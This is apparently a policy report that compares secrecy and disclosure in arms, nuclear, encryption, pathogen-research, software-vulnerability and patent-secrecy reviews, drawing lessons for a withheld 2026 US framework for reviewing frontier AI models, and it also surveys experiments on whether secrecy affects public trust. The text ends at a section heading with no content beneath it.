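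Suppose Germany refuses to sell a sensitive machine tool to a company that it suspects of making missile parts, and the company then tries Italy. Italian officials learn of the suspicion from the notice of Germany's refusal. Italy can still approve the sale, but it has to tell the other members if it does so within three years of the refusal.

The group treats these exchanges as "privileged diplomatic communications." A public notice would show the buyer what officials had learned about it, and might tell a less careful seller elsewhere that the buyer was looking for a supplier. This secrecy has caused relatively little controversy, probably because it does not hide any duty from exporters. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, similarly publishes its guidelines and control lists, while its members share their refusals in confidence.

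Wassenaar's members negotiate the lists in private, which can lead to mistakes. In 2013 they added certain software for breaking into computers. When BIS published a draft rule in 2015 to apply the change, security researchers objected that it would also restrict the tools and reports they used to find and fix flaws. BIS did not adopt the draft, and the members narrowed the entry in 2017.

The arrangement also offers some precedent for private letters. In a 2003 statement on unlisted goods, its members agreed to require a licence when officials inform an exporter that the goods may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo. BIS's is-informed letters work similarly, but the June 2026 letter was much broader because it covered foreign persons everywhere, including those in allied countries.

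### Arms sales that outsiders can count

American law requires the government to notify Congress before concluding a large arms sale to another country. The Pentagon's arms-sales agency posts the notices for government-to-government sales online. Each notice gives the buyer, the weapons, the estimated cost, the main contractors and a short justification. Notices are normally unclassified, but officials can classify some details if disclosing them would clearly harm national security. Congress then has a few weeks to review the sale and can pass a resolution to block it, which the President can veto.

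Disputes over disclosure of arms sales have been about sales that avoided the usual notice or waiting period. Few people object to secrecy about a missile's technical details. In May 2019, the first Trump administration declared an emergency so that it could sell arms to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan without waiting for Congress. Both chambers voted to block some of the sales, but Trump vetoed the resolutions. The State Department's inspector general found in 2020 that officials had also approved thousands of transfers to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, each too small to require a notice.

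Officials can keep a large sale below a value threshold by splitting it into smaller ones, just as a customer can split a computing job between data centres. Published totals would reveal the pattern even if each small sale stayed confidential.

Every quarter, the British government reports how many export licences it granted and refused for each destination, with the type of goods and, for standard licences, their value. It does not name the exporters, so readers could see, for example, that licences for a country at war had doubled, but not which companies supply it. The figures are less informative about open licences, which allow repeated shipments and have no fixed value.

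Statistics also cannot show whether officials had good reasons for their decisions. Campaigners against British arms sales to Saudi Arabia went to court to test the government's reasoning, and judges heard some of the evidence in private. In 2019, the Court of Appeal ruled that the government acted unlawfully because it had not assessed whether earlier Saudi air strikes in Yemen broke international humanitarian law. The government made the assessment and resumed licensing in 2020. The court could publicly describe the flaw in the officials' method without releasing the intelligence they had relied on.

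### Nuclear equipment and nuclear advice

Two American agencies share most of the work of approving nuclear exports, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is much more open than the other. It licenses exports of reactors and their critical components, as the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for Enhanced U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2020) notes. Outsiders can generally read applications in its public docket, apart from trade secrets and security details, and can ask for a hearing.

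The Energy Department authorises exports of nuclear know-how under regulations called Part 810. If an American company wants to ship a reactor vessel to Saudi Arabia, its application goes into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public docket. If it wants to advise Saudi engineers on building a reactor, it needs a Part 810 authorisation, which outsiders may never hear about.

In 2017 the Department of Energy quickly authorised American companies to hold discussions with Saudi Arabia, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March 2019 The Daily Beast revealed that Energy Secretary Rick Perry had granted six Part 810 authorisations, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. The department said the companies had asked it to keep the approvals confidential.

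Companies competing for a contract have good reason to hide their plans from rivals, but that does not explain why the department had not told Congress. Thomas Countryman, a former senior State Department official, said the administration had not followed "the spirit or the letter" of the Atomic Energy Act (Common Dreams, 2019). *KSA and Part 810* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) cited a Congressional Research Service analysis showing that the law required officials to inform Congress about such authorisations.

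Legislators were especially concerned because Saudi Arabia had not agreed to limits on uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Critics suspected the administration was using the approvals to bypass a formal cooperation agreement, which the two countries still had to negotiate and which Congress could have reviewed.

Earlier that month, Senators Marco Rubio and Robert Menendez had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to investigate the administration's nuclear talks with Saudi Arabia. GAO's *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020) therefore examined the talks rather than the Part 810 approvals. GAO found eight contacts in which the two sides discussed nuclear cooperation and five more in which they may have. For several of these, it could not establish which American agencies took part or even knew about the contact.

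The investigators also could not determine whether officials had kept Congress "fully and currently informed," as the Atomic Energy Act requires. Officials briefed the relevant committees in December 2017 and January 2018, but apparently did not brief them again until more than a year after formal negotiations in March 2018. Congressional staff said legislators sometimes learned of developments from other sources and had to hold up nominations to get information.

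Al-Monitor (2020) reported that the White House, the State Department and the Energy Department gave GAO auditors no substantive information about the nuclear cooperation negotiations. State Department officials insisted that they consistently informed Congress, but the GAO replied that the limited information they had provided "does not support this position," according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Seeks Light on Nuclear Cooperation Talks*.

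The overseers could not get the information either, which seriously weakens the case for replacing public disclosure with confidential oversight. Legislators could have seen the approvals in a public docket without having to ask.

The State Department accepted the GAO's recommendation to brief the committees regularly, and by July 2021 it was contacting their staff every quarter to arrange briefings. The recommendation covered negotiations, so it did not require the Energy Department to publish Part 810 approvals. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia have since signed a formal cooperation agreement.

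### Encryption licences in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of bits, can read it. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated most strong encryption as a weapon and consulted the NSA about licences. The National Research Council described how this worked in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had ordered.

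The criteria were fairly clear for products with weak encryption. Mass-market software qualified for lighter controls if it used one of two named algorithms with a 40-bit key. To prove this, a company encrypted test data with a random key from the State Department, and officials checked the result. But the department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter instead of the *Federal Register*, and could change them without asking for public comment.

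Officials generally judged applications for stronger products case by case. They did not always explain a refusal, sometimes because the reasons were classified, and no independent body heard appeals. One company was still waiting after more than a year for a licence that its government contacts had described as a formality. Another was reluctant to build its software from separate modules, because officials might refuse a licence if they thought a foreign buyer could swap in stronger encryption.

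Even the meaning of "export" was uncertain. If an American posted encryption software online and a foreigner downloaded it, the study's committee found no formal document that specified whether the upload or the download was the export. In March 1994, a State Department official suggested in a letter that posting the software was allowed if, for example, the file's name changed every few minutes and a notice limited its use to the United States and Canada. The letter gave formal guidance only to its recipient. Companies that offer AI models to foreigners face similar uncertainty about what counts as an export.

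Officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Companies said that they did not apply if officials had discouraged them in preliminary talks, and that the official figures left out the time they spent negotiating product changes before applying. Both accounts could be true, because an approval rate can make a control look milder than it is. Statistics on AI reviews could be misleading in the same way if developers change or delay their models after informal talks.

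Companies that sold encryption products had a strong incentive not to complain about the controls, because they needed the same officials to approve their next product. Some spoke to a National Research Council committee only in confidence. NSA officials thought their relations with the industry were fairly harmonious, but the Council warned that companies' silence was not evidence of support. The officials who ran the controls overestimated how far companies accepted them as legitimate.

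### What the cleared committee concluded

Thirteen of the 16 members of a National Research Council committee on encryption policy had clearances and received classified briefings. The council reported that those 13 agreed that people could debate the policy reasonably without the classified details. The committee published its findings in full, with no classified annex.

The committee distinguished between general policy and particular decisions. An official deciding on a particular sale may need to know what a certain country's intelligence service is doing, but people debating the overall policy need to know only that some foreign governments are friendly and others are hostile.

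Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, had argued in 1982 that the public cannot review the reasons for protecting information because they are often more sensitive than the information itself. The National Research Council committee accepted that disclosure can do real damage. It cited press reports in 1986 that the United States had deciphered Libyan messages, after which Libya changed its codes. But it called the claim that critics would agree with a policy if they knew the secrets behind it "essentially a plea for trust." That claim is unlikely to convince people who already suspect officials of hiding a bad policy.

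The committee's conclusion is unusually good evidence because most of its members had seen the secrets. They included a retired NSA official and people sceptical of the government. The committee could not be certain that the agencies had told it everything, but the agencies had good reason to present their strongest case. The conclusion applies to the general policy, so it does not support publishing intelligence about a particular buyer.

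The committee recommended making 56-bit encryption easy to export, with companies giving the government their source code and other technical details in confidence. Approved companies could get stronger products more quickly if they agreed to provide decrypted information when the law required it. On request, the government would disclose either the list of approved companies or the criteria for joining it. This is a useful precedent for the review framework's trusted partners.

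The committee also suggested deadlines. For example, if the NSA had approved a licence and the State Department did not refuse it within 14 days, the company would get it automatically. This is safer than De Mooy's proposal for AI models because the NSA would already have finished its review.

### The Bernstein case and the move to published criteria

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the encryption controls in court. As a doctoral student, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for the program and, at first, for his academic paper about it. He exchanged letters with officials but could not find out how the rules applied to his work, so he sued.

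President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department in late 1996, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*. Officials still decided many cases individually, based on whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. A trial judge ruled for the plaintiff in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* in August 1997 but put her order on hold during the government's appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on the case.

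In May 1999, two of the three appeals judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) agreed with the district judge. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain their ideas, so requiring a licence to publish it online restricted speech. They objected that officials had "boundless discretion," that an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the President, and that a refused applicant could not go to court. They also cited the National Research Council's finding that companies were afraid to complain. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for building encryption machines, since most people want to use it rather than read it.

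That September, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. They never ruled on it, because the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the case returned to the trial court. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent.

By then, the government had begun to replace individual licences with published criteria. FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* explains that products meeting the criteria in the Commerce Department's regulations qualified for a licence exception, so companies did not need individual licences for them. At first, stronger products generally had to include key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the key, but the government later dropped that condition.

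Under today's regulations, the specific encryption controls can apply to products whose key length exceeds a published threshold, which is 56 bits for the most common kind of encryption. Companies can export most such products under an exception, in some cases after sending BIS technical details and waiting 30 days. De Mooy points out that officials published the bit lengths but kept their assessment methods classified.

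| Control | What is public | What is confidential | What caused a dispute | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group | The rule, as control lists | Members' refusals and their reasons | Wassenaar's wording on intrusion software | Members narrowed the entry |
| Large American arms sales | The rule, each proposed sale and a short reason | Sensitive technical details and intelligence | Emergency sales, and transfers too small for a notice | Congress voted to block some sales, but the President vetoed the resolutions |
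| British export licences | The rule and quarterly statistics | Exporters' names and most evidence | Whether officials had properly assessed sales to Saudi Arabia | A court made the government reassess them |
| Nuclear equipment | The rule, applications and decisions | Trade secrets and security details | No comparable dispute over hidden approvals | The public docket continued |
| Nuclear know-how under Part 810 | The rule | The Saudi approvals and the reasons for them | Congress had not heard about the approvals | Congress got regular briefings on negotiations |
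| Encryption before the reforms | The general rule and the 40-bit limit | Many reasons, and the working standard for stronger products | Unpredictable decisions and limits on publishing code | The government published criteria and created exceptions |

Foreign-investment reviews follow a similar pattern, with confidential cases and published yearly statistics.

### What carries over to AI models

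These older controls strongly support publishing the rule and the procedure for AI models. They offer weaker support for publishing a single number, because key length measures the strength of encryption better than any available number measures a model's danger.

An encrypted message can be broken by testing every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 56-bit key therefore has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. The committee described a demonstration in which one workstation broke a 40-bit key in about a week. The same machine would have needed more than 1,200 years for a 56-bit key. Because testing every key always remains an option, key length limits how hard an algorithm can be to break, although a badly designed one might be easier. Officials could thus be confident that they could break the encryption in any product with a short enough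 key.

The computing power used to train an AI model doesn't set a similar upper limit on what the model can do. De Mooy, who calls computing power "a screen, not a definition of risk," notes that further training can change a model's abilities without putting it above a computing threshold.

Applying a 56-bit algorithm three times with different keys gives much stronger protection, so the committee wanted exported encryption products to prevent this. Combining AI models raises a similar problem. De Mooy warns that important abilities increasingly come from systems in which several models share information and use tools, and that a review of a single model can miss them. An encryption company could block repeated use within its own product, but an AI developer can't easily stop customers from connecting its model to someone else's.

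The older controls changed slowly. The committee complained in 1996 that the encryption rules had not changed significantly for four years, long enough for several generations of products. It expected 56-bit encryption to remain good enough for most purposes for another decade. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights non-profit, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a purpose-built machine. Experts misjudged how long a limit based on something as simple as key length would remain adequate, so officials should expect to revise any threshold for AI models often.

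International control lists may change too slowly to keep up with AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement's members decide by consensus, so one country can delay a change that all the others want. This is a good reason for national agencies to act first, but not for them to keep their rules secret.

The case for secret tests is stronger for AI models than it was for encryption. The test for 40-bit software had one correct answer, which showed that the product used the approved algorithm, whereas a test of a model's hacking ability loses its value once developers have seen the questions.

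Bernstein's free-speech argument applies only partly to AI. The judges reasoned that people use source code to exchange ideas, and stressed that they were not treating all software as expression. People do not read a model's weights to learn another researcher's ideas. A paper or short program explaining a new training method would be much more like Snuffle. The judges' complaints about unlimited discretion and missing deadlines also apply to the June 2026 letter, but they would have the same constitutional force only if the letter restricted speech.

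Congress could also repeat the 1996 study. An independent committee with clearances could read the review framework, the hacking benchmark and the evidence behind the June letter, then say publicly whether the secret parts matter to the general policy. The earlier committee took 18 months from its first meeting, and AI developers now release several generations of models in that time. A new committee would have to work faster, or concentrate on the procedures and let others assess particular models.

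## What reviews of pathogen research and software flaws disclose

Reviews of pathogen research and software flaws resemble reviews of AI models more closely than arms or nuclear controls do, because the danger usually comes from knowledge rather than from goods that can be stopped at a port. Nobody can take back a method once it is published, so the officials who run these reviews have a good reason for secrecy, yet they have often disclosed a great deal.

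### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011, two research teams separately altered H5N1, a bird-flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, submitted his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review both papers before publication.

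The board unanimously advised the teams to publish their general conclusion, that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, but to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements, including a signed article in which the board's members explained their reasoning and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

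The plan depended on getting the missing details to people who needed them, such as scientists watching for similar mutations in wild birds. In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought together 22 people to consider the plan. They read the full and shortened versions under tight security and concluded that shortening the papers would not work. Nobody had a practical way to share the details with laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. A knowledgeable scientist could also work out the missing details, because the teams had used well-known methods.

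Both teams then revised their papers, and the board met again in late March. In a closed session, it considered the new versions, unpublished data about the virus and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers did not show how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, and that the details could help health officials monitor outbreaks. The minority thought someone could soon misuse Fouchier's data, and doubted that monitoring would benefit much in the near term. The government accepted the board's advice in April, and both journals published the papers later that year.

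The board had different papers and more information when it voted the second time, so the second vote does not prove that the first was a mistake. Outsiders could follow the disagreement unusually well because they knew that a third of the voting members had objected to one paper, and why, but they could not judge how much the classified briefing had mattered.

### From the 2012 policy to the 2026 ban

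While the board was deliberating in March 2012, the government issued a policy for regularly reviewing federally funded research on certain dangerous pathogens. It issued more policies in 2014, 2017 and 2024. Scientists could learn from these policies which research needed a review, but the public learned much less about the results. In 2018, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services approved new flu experiments by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups without announcing it. The press revealed the approvals the following year, and the department kept its reviews private. As with the nuclear approvals for Saudi Arabia, the dispute arose because the government had given permission in secret.

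The 2024 policy did not take effect as planned. It was due to start on May 6, 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) said earlier oversight had lacked "adequate enforcement, transparency, and top-down oversight."

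The administration published its replacement review rules more than ten months late. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced them on July 28, 2026. Six days later, a White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast its framework for reviewing AI models, which it was withholding.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research," which is research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven listed ways, such as helping it spread, and that could seriously harm society. A single new review body must examine any project that might have such a result before an agency can fund it.

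The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days in urgent cases. It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise national security, laboratory safety, trade secrets or personal information. It must also provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, although the policy does not specify whether the names will be public. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the body and have until mid-January 2027 to write the new terms into grants. An existing suspension of potentially dangerous projects continues until the new system is working.

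SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make the rules less clear. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the rules' broad categories could hamper the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

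The vagueness is partly deliberate, because the government replaced lists with a judgement about risk. A scientist now has to decide whether experts would expect a dangerous result with "non-trivial likelihood." It is reportedly also unclear what counts as a "national-security risk" under the AI framework, but a start-up that hasn't seen the framework can't suggest better wording.

The policy also does not ban purely computational research, even if someone uses software to design a new pathogen, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. This gap matters for AI, and the classified benchmark for AI models does not fill it because it measures only hacking.

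### Software flaws that the government keeps

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. An intelligence agency that finds one can use it to break into a foreign computer, or tell the maker so that everyone can install a fix. While the agency keeps the flaw secret, criminals or foreign spies may find it too. The US government decides whether to tell the maker through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

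*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day, describes how the government decides whether to disclose a software flaw. The agency that finds the flaw recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies then have five days to say how either choice would affect their work, and a board votes if they can't agree. The agency has seven business days to disclose the flaw if the board decides it should. Otherwise, the board must reconsider every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign adversaries are using the flaw. Some flaws are exempt, including those that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement.

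The government created the process in 2010 but kept its existence classified until 2014. That year, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, and Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process to support its denial. The government released the charter in 2016 in response to a lawsuit. The White House published a revised version in November 2017, after the government lost control of hacking tools that others then used in attacks around the world, as The Washington Times (2017) recounts. The charter names the participating agencies and sets out what they must consider, but decisions about particular flaws remain classified.

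During the first few years, secrecy also hid that agencies were ignoring the charter. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing flaws then, and that it did so internally rather than through the full process. Outsiders could not object because the process was a deep secret in Pozen's sense.

The government has a poor record of keeping its promises to report on software flaws. In 2017 it promised to publish yearly figures to "further inform the public," according to ITPro Today's *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*. Congress later required a classified yearly report to its intelligence committees. The statute, reproduced on congress.wiki, also requires an unclassified appendix with the number of flaws disclosed and the number known to have been repaired. Zero Day reported in early 2025 that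 the government should have produced an appendix for every year since 2018 but had made only one public. The law lets officials skip a report that would duplicate another, which might explain some of the gaps.

The only published appendix, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, fills less than a page. It reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years. It lists the number repaired as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

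The law does not require the government to publish the number of flaws it kept, and the appendix omits it. Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. If that was true in 2023, they reviewed at most 43 and kept about four, but if they reviewed 200, they kept 161. The published figure of 39 disclosed flaws is consistent with either case, and it excludes the exempt flaws.

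An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who released the appendix, complained that the public also does not know how often the agencies disagree, or how often those that want to use flaws outvote those that want to repair them. The biosecurity board published this kind of information when it reported its 12-to-6 vote. A foreign government could not learn from yearly totals of divided votes which of its computers was vulnerable.

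Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the process has to change because AI is about to uncover many more vulnerabilities. If that happens, agencies would probably have to sort flaws by general rules, since they can debate a few dozen one at a time but not thousands. Publishing those rules would then matter more than it does now.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

The patent system hides knowledge more completely than either of these reviews. Under the rules described in its Federal Register notice (2025), the patent office must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security. The office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License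 Forms*.

Outsiders can still find out how many orders are in effect. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit, has published yearly totals from the patent office, some of which it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. FAS (2016) reported 5,680 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2016. Over the next year the government imposed 132 and lifted 28, which left 5,784, according to FAS (2017). A less authoritative source, the patent-law video *Your patent sucks*, puts the total for 2025 at 6,543.

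Most orders cover inventions developed with government support, but 39 of the new orders in 2017 restricted private inventors whose work the government had no property interest in. FAS calls these orders "constitutionally suspect" because they stop private citizens from speaking. They are a closer precedent for AI developers, who mostly build their models with private money.

The totals suggest that yearly review rarely ends an order. In 2017 the government lifted about one in 200 of the orders in effect at the start of the year. Many of the inventions may remain dangerous for decades, or officials may renew the orders without much thought. The figures don't show which, but someone with a clearance and no stake in the answer could read a random sample of the renewed orders to find out. An AI restriction that expires unless officials renew it would need a similar outside check, or it could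 easily become permanent.

### How far the pattern fits AI models

All these regimes now publish their basic rules and keep at least some technical details confidential. They differ mainly in how much outsiders learn about their decisions.

| Review | The rule | The decisions | The reasons and evidence | The overall statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bird-flu papers | Public | Public, with the votes | Public on both sides, except for the classified briefing and other sensitive data | Not needed for two papers |
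| Pathogen research under the 2026 policy | Public | A public report every year | As much as the review body can safely release | Possible from the yearly report |
| Software flaws | Public since 2016 | Classified | Classified | One incomplete report by early 2025 |
| Patent secrecy orders | Public | Known to the inventor | Mostly secret | Yearly totals |

Officials have good reason to keep their decisions about software flaws secret. If they announced that they were withholding details of a flaw in a certain program, its maker and hostile hackers would start looking for it. A decision to delay an AI model is more like the decision about the bird-flu papers, because announcing it does not show anyone how to attack a computer.

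The results of a model test can be divided in a similar way. Suppose a government laboratory finds that a new model can break into hospital computers through an unknown flaw in a scheduling program. The laboratory could publish the general finding that the model is unusually good at such attacks, as CAISI did in its evaluations before officials halted them. It could tell the program's maker about the flaw privately and publish the details after the maker fixes it.

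The World Health Organization's meeting showed that withholding details achieves little if other people can easily work them out. Anthropic made a similar point about Fable 5 when it reported that less capable models could find the same flaws. However, an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can give chosen users access and later withdraw it, which the flu researchers could not do with their findings. An open model is much more like a published paper in this respect. In March 2012, the biosecurity board was still calling for a way to share dangerous findings selectively, whereas trusted partners already have selective access to AI models.

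The comparison is weaker on timing. The journals held the bird-flu papers for months, which allowed time for an international meeting, revisions and a second vote. A company with a finished model may lose customers to a competitor every week, and the AI framework allows officials only 30 days. Reviewers can't work out their principles under that pressure, so they need criteria before the model arrives. The biosecurity board similarly concluded from its own experience that reviewers should identify dangerous research early, not when a paper is ready to print.

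The pathogen policy also differs legally from AI review because it works mainly by attaching conditions to federal money. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation. A university can avoid the conditions by giving up the grant, but an AI developer that pays for its own work has no equivalent choice if officials back a voluntary review with the threat of export controls.

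Finally, the government can have its own use for what a review uncovers. The NSA breaks into foreign computers, and its director also decides which AI models count as dangerously capable of hacking. The agency could benefit if only the government and a few partners had a powerful model for a long time before its release. The process for software flaws at least gives a vote to agencies that defend computers, but the executive order only requires the director to consult other officials about the AI threshold. A yearly count of the cases in which those officials disagreed would show whether anyone was challenging the director, without identifying any model.

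## Whether secrecy costs trust and business

Critics of the AI controls predict that secrecy will make the public trust officials less, give large developers an advantage over small ones, and drive customers to Chinese models. Experiments on other kinds of government decisions give some support to the prediction about trust. The advantage for large developers is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The evidence about customers moving to Chinese models mostly shows what happens when they lose access to a model, and they would also have lost access under a fully public order.

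### Whether people accept secret decisions

Political scientists study secrecy by describing the same decision to randomly chosen groups and varying what each group hears about how officials reached it. Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, did this with 2,575 people from a representative German panel. Participants rated an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia, on either trade or the environment. One third of them read nothing about the negotiations, another third read that all proposals went online immediately, and the rest read that the talks were secret and only the results came out afterwards. The table shows the estimated share of each group who rated the agreement positively.

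| Agreement | No information about the talks | Open talks | Secret talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 44% | 56% | 36% |
| Environment | 76% | 76% | 57% |

Secrecy lowered approval of both agreements by an average of about 16 percentage points, while openness raised approval of only the less popular one. Participants who read about secret talks still knew that the results were public. The US government has finished its review framework but not published it, so the public might react more strongly to that secrecy. But people may expect more secrecy about hacking than about trade with Australia.

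Public acceptance of secrecy also depends on the reason for it. In a survey experiment, Myrick's *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (2023) found that American adults generally dislike secret negotiations. They accept them more readily when the talks involve sensitive information or when secrecy makes an agreement more likely, and less readily when a government wants to avoid criticism at home. Officials could plausibly cite sensitive information to defend keeping the hacking test classified. They have given no reason for withholding the framework, and Forlini noted in August that they might not want input from outside experts. People who suspect that motive are unlikely to accept the secrecy.

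Secrecy can also make evidence more persuasive. In three experiments on American foreign policy, *The Secrecy Heuristic* found that people took secrecy as a sign of quality and, for example, thought government documents contained better information when they were secret. Some people might therefore find a classified report on Fable 5 more convincing than the same report made public, which would help officials win acceptance without making the report more accurate.

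### Giving reasons and showing the process

Officials can explain a decision without letting the public watch them make it. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) compared the two approaches in experiments about decisions at a school. People were more willing to accept the procedure if they learned the reasons for a decision, even when the decision-makers had met in private and gave those reasons only afterwards. Letting people watch the discussion increased acceptance further only if the argument they saw was respectful and rational.

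Officials who suspend an AI model could probably gain much of the available public acceptance by publishing a short account of their reasons, without releasing records of their negotiations with the developer. Showing heated phone calls between Anthropic and the White House might even have made the order less acceptable.

A larger study found that giving reasons does not always add much to trust. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (2019), Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues surveyed 1,546 Dutch adults about the regulators of schools, health care and financial markets. A control group read only a general description of one regulator. The other groups also read that the regulator had given a rule-breaker a second chance and later imposed a penalty. Some also read the reasons for the penalty, the procedure behind it, or both.

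Reading about the decisions raised trust in the education and health regulators, but had no statistically significant effect on trust in the financial one. Giving reasons raised trust more than the other kinds of disclosure did, but only for the education regulator. The overall effect was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in trust. Some of the effect may have come from learning that a regulator had punished a rule-breaker, which the control group did not know.

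The result for the financial regulator may be the most relevant to AI. Only 28 per cent of participants said they had a reasonably good idea of what it did, compared with more than half for each of the others. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that disclosure may do less to make a regulator seem familiar when its work is abstract and technical. The NSA's tests of AI models are at least as technical, so publishing the details might have little effect on the general public, though developers would value them.

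Openness can also make people think less of their government. *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments with 381 Dutch and 279 South Korean students. Korean students who read a full account of how their government had made decisions about identity theft rated its competence almost a point lower on a five-point scale than students who read nothing. A similar account of decisions about air pollution had no significant effect on Dutch students. The two countries' experiments dealt with different topics and levels of government, so culture may not explain the whole difference.

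Knowing that they have a right to information may not make people trust the government more either. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) told some American adults about the Freedom of Information Act. This generally made no difference to their trust in government agencies, or lowered it slightly. Officials therefore can't assume that people will trust the AI framework more because anyone may request a copy, especially when officials refuse the requests.

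Decisions about dangerous models may be particularly hard to make acceptable to the public. De Fine Licht (2014) argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* that transparency is less effective when a policy involves trade-offs over human life, death or well-being. The paper's experiment had over 1,000 participants (Business of Government, 2014). An official asks the public to accept this kind of trade-off when explaining that a model could help hospitals defend their computers but could also help someone attack them.

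Overall, the evidence suggests that openness has a modest benefit. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* combined the results of 49 studies and found that transparency raised trust slightly on average, but that openness about decision-making did less than other kinds. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) challenges the theory that people's willingness to accept a decision depends strongly on how the government made it.

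Trust is also a poor measure of a disclosure's quality. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that any form of explanation increased trust in the police's automated recommendations. They suggest that people may respond to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation contains. A government could exploit this by publishing a reassuring but empty summary of its AI framework. According to the review *25 Years of Transparency Research*, transparency does more to reduce corruption and increase participation than to build trust. Concern about favouritism is therefore a better reason to publish the framework than the hope of increasing trust in officials.

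Opinion polls do not settle whether secrecy about AI controls reduces public trust. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports Semafor's observation that American opinion is moving towards guardrails on AI, but someone can want strict reviews and be content for the NSA to conduct them in secret. A better survey would describe the same restriction on a model to several groups. Researchers could tell one group that officials had published the standard, another that they had published only their reasons, and a third that everything was classified.

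### What large developers gained

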